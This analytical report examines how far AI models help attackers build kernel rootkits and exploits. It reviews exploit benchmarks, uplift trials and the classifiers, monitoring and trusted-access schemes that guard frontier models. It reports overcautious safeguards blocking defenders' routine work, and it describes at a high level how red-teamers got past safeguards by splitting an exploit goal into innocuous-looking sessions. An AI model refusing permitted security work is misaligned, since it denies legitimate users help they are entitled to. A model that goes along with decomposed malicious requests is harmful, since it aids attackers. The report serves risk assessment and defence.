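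Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months, so the revision alone roughly doubles a forecast for one year ahead. The estimates also depend on the institute's cap on tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable task length. The institute's researchers cautioned against reading any single benchmark as a precise measure.

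The time an expert needs to write a rootkit would predict when models will be able to do it only if kernel malware resembled the tasks in the institute's collection and time were the main obstacle. More programming time doesn't get a driver signed, and working longer on a rootkit doesn't show an attacker how long it will stay hidden. The trend is more useful as a warning that old test results go out of date. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly quadruples in nine months.

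Google DeepMind's test suite from 2025 is already out of date by this standard. Its researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and wrote 50 challenges covering different phases of an attack. Unlike the simulations above, the suite included malware development. A Gemini 2.0 model solved 12 of the 50 challenges. This suggests that models of that generation were unreliable at attack tasks in general, but we can't infer from it how well they wrote kernel code, let alone how well current models do.

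### Mythos Preview and kernel flaws

Several 2026 tests did involve the kernel, but they were about finding and exploiting flaws in it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic gave the model a program's source code on an isolated system and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw, and a final copy checked whether the reports were real and important.

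The model found a number of memory flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of these into a working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did much better at local attacks, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine gains root. In nearly a dozen cases it gained root by combining two, three or four flaws.

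The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker root access over the internet without an account. This took several hours, with no human help after the initial request. The target was favourable because the protections that would normally stop such an attack did not apply to that code.

In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each. More than half the attempts succeeded. The model could have learned about some of the flaws in training, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model's exploits for previously unknown flaws were just as sophisticated.

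Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic published it. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of some of the reports, which will let it prove later that it had them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that releasing GPT-5.5 didn't cause a catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe is better evidence about what attackers did with such a model than about what it can do.

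These results matter for kernel malware because an attacker needs root before installing a rootkit, and an exploit can provide it. An exploit can sometimes also give kernel privileges on a machine that loads only signed modules. A model that is good at exploits may therefore help attackers past an obstacle that programming skill alone can't remove. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, but expect hard barriers to remain important. By that reasoning, models should make it much easier to adapt a rootkit to many kernel versions, while signature checks should keep most of their value wherever attackers can't bypass them.

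A model can run an exploit, see whether it gives root, and try again if it doesn't. Checking whether a rootkit will go unnoticed for months is much harder. Mythos Preview may well be able to write a good rootkit, but Anthropic didn't ask it to in its tests.

### Several models on the same kernel flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. A model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a protected flag. A second AI agent checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw and not an easier one. For the main comparison, the researchers switched off the models' safeguards and the target systems' standard defences.

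| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |

The kernel was the hardest target for all four models. The best model overall wasn't the best at the kernel, so a general cyber score is an imperfect guide to kernel skill. The number of kernel exploits jumped from one with GPT-5.4 to 22 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI later claimed that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to exploit 948 Linux kernel flaws, which suggests that the figure of 22 is badly out of date.

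Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym but more than half of the 40 it attempted in Anthropic's test. These results are compatible because Anthropic let the model choose which flaws to attempt and combine them with others, whereas ExploitGym assigned each flaw and counted only exploits that used it. Some of ExploitGym's kernel flaws also came from an automated bug-finding service rather than a contest in which people had already exploited them, so a few may not be exploitable. Neither percentage is the probability that an attacker using the model would break into a particular machine.

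### OpenAI's evidence for the "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had them. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

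OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a standard test made up of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

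In the test most relevant to the kernel, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used, hardened operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. Within 12 hours, Astra had a working exploit that raised an ordinary user's privileges. OpenAI's card describes an exploit that used one of the flaws, but two days earlier the company had written that Astra combined several.

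Targets described as "hardened" can also have different protections. In a similar test on a browser, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the official release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit. Irregular, an outside company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because the targets and conditions did, since Irregular tested without public internet access. They leave some doubt about how many well-protected systems Astra can break into.

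Two other results are more relevant to malware than the rating. One is from a test of reverse engineering, which Windows rootkit authors need because much of the kernel is undocumented. Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 compiled programs when given four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs were private, so Astra can't have memorised them, but the Windows kernel is far larger than a typical test program.

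The other result is from Irregular's shorter challenges, where Astra's average success rate was 100% in both vulnerability research and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion. OpenAI doesn't explain what the evasion challenges involved, and there were only 22 challenges across all three categories. Still, this gap is what one would expect if models are improving faster at breaking in and writing code than at staying hidden.

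The table compares these results with the work of building and using a rootkit.

| Result | Part of the work it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute's simulated network | Reaching the target and gaining control | Whether the model can avoid detection |
| Linux exploits described by Carlini and colleagues | Gaining root | Whether the model's own kernel code would be stable and hidden |
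| Kernel tasks set by Wang and colleagues | Using a known flaw to enter the kernel | What the attacker could then run there |
| Astra's reverse engineering, reported by OpenAI | Understanding undocumented software | Whether it works as well on the Windows kernel |
| Irregular's evasion challenges, reported by OpenAI | Staying hidden | Whether success would last against real security products |

None of the tests described here had a model build a kernel rootkit and then measured how long the rootkit ran without crashing or being found. Such a test would be possible in a secure laboratory, and AI companies may have run one without publishing the results.

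### Capability and attackers' choices

Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show how many attackers would use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk depends on what a model can do, how often attackers would use it, and how much harm would follow. Benchmarks give only partial evidence about the second. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences.

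Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 questions an attacker might ask a chatbot, most of them worded so that they didn't look malicious. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and were right between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots helped people learn known techniques faster, but didn't greatly reduce costs or let complete novices carry out a whole attack.

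That rating is out of date because models can now carry out long attacks on undefended networks by themselves, but the argument behind it still applies. Attackers want rootkits mainly to evade detection, and evasion is also the area with the least published evidence about models.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the opposing view that nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing works as an early warning. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers still have to set priorities. For kernel malware, the early-warning argument is a good reason to run cheap automated tests on every new model, but not to treat the scores as estimates of uplift.

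### RAND's trial with 157 people

The best public evidence on uplift in hacking comes from a randomised controlled trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers divided 157 participants equally between a group with AI tools and a control group without them. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background, but no group represented expert attackers.

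Participants attempted three complete attack chains, in which each task leads to the next. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and participants had eight hours. The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain weren't statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Results like these can rule out a very large effect, but they can't show whether AI brought people closer to success.

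Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. AI might likewise help someone attempting a rootkit get a compiler working and load a first module, but they might still be stuck when the kernel starts crashing.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, although these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only finishers could understate the speed-up, because if AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average.

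The models' refusals also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, at least for people who hadn't prepared ways around them. That is the right measure for a novice using an ordinary chatbot, but it would underestimate the uplift for an attacker with unrestricted access to the same model.

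### The same challenges a few months later

Within a month of its first report, RAND published a second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and correct its own mistakes, and ran it with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

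Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve challenges that nearly everyone in the trial failed. This is probably right for these challenges, but they tested an agent, not novices, and a novice might misread the task or accept a false report of success. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money.

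The trial's weak results therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, because they come from people asking a 2025 chatbot for advice, whereas an agent can do most of the work itself. The follow-up doesn't settle whether models meaningfully help attackers write kernel malware either, because its targets were passive and capturing a flag tells the agent immediately that it has succeeded. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

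### Who gains more, novices or experts?

In RAND's trial, the novices seemed to gain more than the technical participants, but a competition run by the company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. At least one challenge was attempted by 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents, and the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams made large gains with AI, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

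The competition was much larger than RAND's trial, but it is weaker evidence about AI's causal effect. Teams registered either as human-only or as AI teams, so the two groups may have differed in skill, motivation or preparation before they started. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject, although its conclusion that AI's benefits "are not automatic" doesn't obviously serve that interest.

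Both findings could be true. A chatbot may help novices more with an easy task, because it supplies what they don't know, while an agent may help experts more with a hard task, because they notice when the agent makes a mistake. VoidLink looks more like the second case. Its developer, or the model, had to make ten attempts at hiding network connections, and someone who couldn't tell a real fix from an apparent one might have stopped at the second attempt.

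### A trial with harmless drivers

No published controlled trial seems to have used kernel malware as its task. RAND's trial used general attack challenges, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study of novices working with an AI agent framework, used capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The gap is understandable, because a trial that asked people to write rootkits would create new malware and teach the participants how to make more.

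Researchers could get much of the same information from harmless drivers. A rootkit author has to write code that runs in the kernel, find out why it crashes, and make it work on several versions. So does anyone who writes an ordinary driver. A trial could therefore set two tasks in isolated virtual machines:

- **Build a driver.** Participants write a driver for a simulated temperature sensor with incomplete documentation. They have to work out part of its behaviour for themselves, as developers often do with undocumented parts of Windows.
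- **Update a driver.** Participants receive a working driver for an old Linux kernel and make it run on several newer ones. This resembles what attackers do when they adapt published code, which few of them would write from scratch.

An automated test would then load each driver on kernel versions the participants hadn't seen, run it under heavy use for a day, and unload it. A driver would pass only if it gave correct readings and never crashed the machine. Neither task would involve hiding files, processes or connections.

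The trial would need at least two groups. One would be programmers who use Linux but have never written kernel code, since Elastic's claim about VoidLink concerns people like them. The other would be experienced systems programmers. Researchers would randomly assign people within each group to work with or without AI. Everyone would have search engines, documentation and published code. The AI should be a current agent, not just a chatbot.

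The main outcome would be whether the less experienced participants passed within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and how long the experienced ones took. Researchers should also keep every conversation and crash report so they can tell whether the participant or the model worked out what was going wrong inside the kernel. That evidence is missing in the VoidLink case.

### How many participants it would take

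Suppose 10% of the less experienced participants would pass without AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30%. By the usual conventions, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

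Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.30, and p̄ is their average, 0.20. The result is (1.109 + 0.460)² ÷ 0.04, or about 61.5, so the trial needs 62 people with AI and 62 without. About 6 of the 62 people without AI would pass, compared with about 19 of the 62 with it. A common correction for small counts raises the requirement to 72 per group. If 15% of participants dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 85 per group, or 170 in total.

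The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Change in success rate | People needed in each group, before corrections |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 32 |
| 10% to 30% | 62 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 |
| 58% to 60% | About 9,500 |

The last row shows the earlier hypothetical case of a new model that adds two points to what existing models provide. No one could recruit that many people to write drivers. A trial can realistically measure what AI as a whole adds, but not the small contribution of one more model. An AI company that claims its model's marginal uplift is negligible will therefore have to rely on other evidence.

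By the same formula, if 10% of people could finish a chain unaided, a trial that put all 157 of RAND's participants into a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 18 points, to about 28%. RAND's novices gained 18 points, but they were only some of the 157, so their gain could easily be real and still not be statistically significant.

The test would need fewer experienced programmers, because completion times give more information than pass or fail. Suppose nearly everyone finishes, and the natural logarithm of the completion times has a standard deviation of 0.8, which allows for large differences between programmers. About 21 people per group would then be enough to detect a halving of the typical time. Recruiting even 42 experienced systems programmers for two weeks would be expensive.

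### What the driver trial could and couldn't settle

If current agents barely helped the less experienced group build or update a driver, they would be unlikely to help the same people much with a rootkit, which requires the same skills and more. That result would be strong evidence against Elastic's claim. A large gain would be harder to interpret, because a rootkit must also stay hidden and the trial would not include signature checks or security products.

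Models would also be unlikely to refuse a harmless task, so the trial would come closer than RAND's to measuring their full ability. An attacker would get less help if the model refused some requests. Researchers could estimate this effect separately, without asking anyone to write malware, by giving some participants a model that declines a share of their requests at random.

If a test found a large gain, the next step would be a much smaller study of the parts that only malware needs. A government institute could have a few vetted professionals work in a closed laboratory, with and without a model, while another team tried to detect what they built. The study could record how many days each rootkit stayed hidden from a current EDR product, which none of the tests so far has measured, but it would have too few people to produce precise percentages.

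## What classifiers and access limits prevent

A model that can write kernel code helps attackers only if they can get it to do so. Refusals hindered people in RAND's trial, and developers have since added stricter safeguards. They now train models to refuse, check requests and answers with separate classifiers, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and reserve the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. Published tests suggest that these safeguards make it hard to get exploits from the latest public models. There is much less evidence about kernel malware, which is also harder than exploits to distinguish from legitimate work.

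### Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques for getting the model to help anyway. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test covered only the model's own refusals, so it doesn't mean 8.5% of such attempts would succeed against the public product.

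A model also can't check what users say about themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Many people who say they work in security are telling the truth, so refusing all of them isn't a good solution.

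Safeguard classifiers are separate models, so someone who gets the main model to help still has to get past them. Anthropic uses two stages on Fable 5.1, the public version. A small program called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and picks out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A language model then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

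OpenAI's system also starts with a fast check of the topic. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the threat an answer might pose and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's activations and can pause an answer partway through while a further check determines whether it should continue.

On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, instead of simply refusing them. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, but an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides. For exploit development, this is a big step down, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the previous version of the restricted model, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. For writing a rootkit, the step down may be much smaller, because a model available in late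 2025 was good enough to develop VoidLink.

OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns that a single conversation might not reveal. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes manually. It can then monitor the account more closely, restrict its access or ban it. It can also switch the account to a setting in which Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

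### Daybreak and other trusted access schemes

At launch, the public version of Astra was limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users more access, and Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides a general-purpose model with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models for riskier research, such as exploit development.

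The same model can be far more useful to an approved user. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, which is for approved users. For red-team work, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The ordinary safeguards therefore withhold a lot of help from people who simply ask. Daybreak Blue still has limits. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

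Anthropic similarly restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1. When the model was released in September 2026, Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity didn't yet cover it, though business customers could use it indirectly through a product that scans their code for flaws. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also reserves its most cyber-capable models for vetted defenders.

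Trusted-access schemes depend on knowing who the user is, and the driver-signing certificates offered on criminal forums show how identity checks can fail. OpenAI's threat model includes both stolen accounts and approved users who exceed their permission, and the company requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. One advantage of trusted access over driver signing is that the developer continues to monitor approved users and can cut them off, whereas a malicious driver with a valid signature may keep working until someone finds and blocks it.

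### How hard the safeguards are to get past

The most detailed published results are for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often someone could get a model to write a whole rootkit. In a later version of the test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

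The Hacker News (2026) reported another test of Fable 5, in which an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on harmful requests. The model complied with none of the requests. Some asked for help with evading defences, which is closer to what a rootkit author needs than most of the published tests are. But each request was a single message, whereas a real attacker would keep trying.

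Anthropic also hired outside testers for Fable 5.1:

- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many different tasks.
- **10a Labs** sent more than 6,700 prompts and couldn't get any output that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- **Gray Swan** used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful answers to two, both from the second group.

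These are good results, but 74 hours is only about two weeks of work for one person. A well-funded espionage group that expected to use a jailbreak often could spend months on it.

OpenAI had four outside companies test Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but we can't infer from this how much effort an attacker would need to find a jailbreak. OpenAI's testers had an easier job because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, but they were looking for as many weaknesses as possible, and an attacker may need only one.

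It is also unclear how well any of these results apply to kernel malware. OpenAI judges how serious a cyber jailbreak is partly by whether the jailbroken model can still write browser exploits. A jailbreak that helped only with hiding malware in the kernel might therefore get a low rating. The categories listed for Anthropic's automated test include ransomware, data theft, exploits, remote control of infected machines and malware that copies itself, but not rootkits.

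### Why kernel code is hard to classify

Most people who ask for kernel code have a legitimate reason. Driver authors need to know why their code crashes the machine. EDR developers write drivers that watch other programs and resist being shut down. Malware analysts ask how a rootkit hides so that they can detect it. A rootkit author might ask for any of this in much the same words. Often the resulting program is malicious because someone installs it without the owner's permission, and the code doesn't show that.

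Anthropic tries to block activities that help attackers more than defenders. For instance, it lets all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. This distinction matters more on Windows than on Linux, because outsiders usually get Windows drivers only in compiled form. The rule should make it harder for attackers to find new drivers to abuse, but it also affects defenders who want to check another company's driver before installing it.

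An attacker can also split a large project into parts that look harmless on their own. OpenAI acknowledges that users may combine individually permitted steps across conversations and accounts. It has given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, partly to catch this.

Trajectory Labs showed that attackers can get past Fable 5.1's safeguards by dividing an exploit into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Its testers hid their overall goal in 10 sessions, four of which produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. When the testers stated their goal, the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results by themselves, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but it may not hold for difficult, unusual kernel code.

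Splitting a malware project into parts takes skill, because someone has to know which parts are needed, fit them together and work out why the result crashes. Safeguards that respond to an obviously malicious goal should therefore hinder novices more than experts. A beginner who needs the model to supply the whole plan will find it much harder to hide its purpose. VoidLink's developer, who may have tried to get around refusals, already had a design and some code.

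### A thousand malicious requests in a million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000,000 kernel-related requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of legitimate requests.

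Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged request. The company might accept ten false alarms for every real one if the user just gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it couldn't reasonably ban people on the same evidence.

Looking at each account's history can help a lot. Suppose 50 accounts send 20 malicious requests each, and 99,900 accounts send 10 legitimate requests each. If the company reviews every account with at least three flags, and the classifier's mistakes are random, it will review virtually all of the 50 attackers and only about 11 legitimate users.

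But the false alarms probably fall repeatedly on the same users rather than at random, because an EDR developer whose work looks suspicious will keep asking similar questions. Suppose 200 of the legitimate accounts belong to EDR developers and malware analysts, and the classifier wrongly flags half of their requests. Even if the overall false alarm rate stays at 1%, about 189 of these specialists now end up under review, along with 8 other legitimate users.

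Vetting addresses this problem with information from outside the conversation. If the company has verified the 200 specialists and applies different rules to them, nearly all the remaining accounts under review belong to attackers.

| What the company flags | Malicious | Legitimate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual requests | 950 requests | 9,990 requests | 9% |
| Accounts with three flags, if mistakes are random | 50 accounts | 11 accounts | 82% |
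| The same, if mistakes are concentrated on 200 specialists | 50 accounts | 197 accounts | 20% |
| The same, with those specialists vetted separately | 50 accounts | 8 accounts | 86% |

The last row assumes that no vetted specialist is an attacker or has their account stolen. The example also assumes that attackers keep using the same accounts. If they spread their requests across many new accounts, the company has much less history on each one, although opening and paying for those accounts takes effort and can leave evidence.

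### Complaints from defenders

Security professionals began complaining soon after Fable 5's release. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that ordinary terms such as "CVEs", the standard labels for known vulnerabilities, often triggered the safeguards.

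The same practitioner mistakenly said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Anthropic reported that the fallback happens in under 5% of all sessions. As The Hacker News explains, this includes sessions where the safeguards were triggered correctly, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower.

The low average doesn't contradict the complaints, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, the overall figure could still be below 5%, yet the product would be nearly useless for a malware analyst.

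thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "overeager" and focused on avoiding missed attacks. Anthropic largely accepted this. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying it had tuned them "conservatively" to release the model safely and quickly, and was working to reduce false positives.

The complaints above seem to be partly out of date. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. None of the complaints was specifically about kernel work, where safeguards probably block defenders more often than average.

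OpenAI likewise acknowledged that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work that doesn't look related to security. Building a driver and testing it repeatedly could easily be one of those tasks.

OpenAI's main answer is to approve more defenders. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 major security vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) argues that organisations can then benefit through products they already use. CrowdStrike, which makes EDR software, uses the models, although the example in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* is about assessing cloud risks, not writing drivers. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that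 the company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support.

Independent researchers may still find it harder to get approved than large security companies do, even though OpenAI lets individuals apply. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but a company makes roughly that decision when it withholds its best tools from users it hasn't approved. Some restriction may well be justified, because the alternative is to give everyone the same tools, including attackers. Developers could defend the restrictions more easily if they published how many security professionals they turn away and how long approval takes.

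### What the safeguards cost attackers

Safeguards can reduce uplift even if a determined attacker eventually gets past them. In the earlier invented example, a skilled developer needs six months to write a rootkit without AI and one month with it. If refusals and banned accounts stretch that one month to three, the model saves the developer three months instead of five, so the safeguards have removed 40% of the uplift in time even though the developer still finishes the rootkit.

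Classifiers and access limits also create evidence. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so an investigator who notices something suspicious can check what else the user asked. Google's knowledge of APT27's requests shows how useful such records can be. Spies who hope to stay hidden for months have especially good reason not to leave their plans on an AI company's servers. But the policy also requires EDR vendors who use these models on confidential code to let Anthropic store that code.

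Critics reply that determined attackers will switch to alternatives such as open-weight models, while defenders who follow the rules put up with the restrictions. The strength of this objection depends on how much worse the alternatives are. If only the best restricted models can reliably exploit a well-protected system, keeping attackers away from them prevents something important. A refusal by one model achieves much less if many others can write a kernel module and help fix its crashes.

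Current safeguards therefore probably do more to prevent the development of new kernel exploits than the writing of rootkits. Among people trying to write rootkits, they should most hinder those who need a lot of guidance, such as programmers who know Linux but have never worked in the kernel. Researchers could test this by giving some participants Mythos 5.1 and others Opus 4.8 for the harmless driver tasks described earlier. If both groups did equally well, sending a rootkit author's requests to the older model would do little to slow the author.

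## What open-weight models make available

An attacker who cannot get help from a guarded model can switch to an open-weight one. Its developer has published the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. For that attacker, the help a guarded frontier model gives should be compared with what the best open-weight model can already do.

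In the earlier invented example, the skilled developer needs one month to write a rootkit with unrestricted access to a frontier model, and three months when safeguards get in the way. Suppose the developer could finish in two months with an open-weight model. The guarded model would then offer no advantage, and its safeguards would delay the developer by one month instead of two. If the work took five months with the open-weight model, the developer would do better to use the guarded model, and the safeguards would cause the full two-month delay. The value of safeguards therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail frontier models in the work a rootkit requires. Attackers can also use both, and a guarded model that helps with ordinary driver problems may help a little even someone who has a good open-weight model.

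### No account to ban and no log to search

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work because every request passes through the developer's servers. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer never sees the requests, and the attackers have no reason to run a classifier that would block them. The developer also can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

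Refusal training is one of the few safeguards that remain when a model's weights are released. People who have the weights can often undo it, but they may not need to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits step by step. Kernel code rarely has an obviously malicious purpose, so such refusals would probably do little to stop a rootkit author.

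Private use also leaves less evidence. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. That may be partly because some of the documentation comes from AI companies, which can't report on what people do with private copies. Traces of an open-weight model in malware don't prove that the attacker ran the model privately. Whoever wrote deepseek_rootkit could have used DeepSeek's online service, where the company can see requests and close accounts.

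### Hardware, skill and reliability

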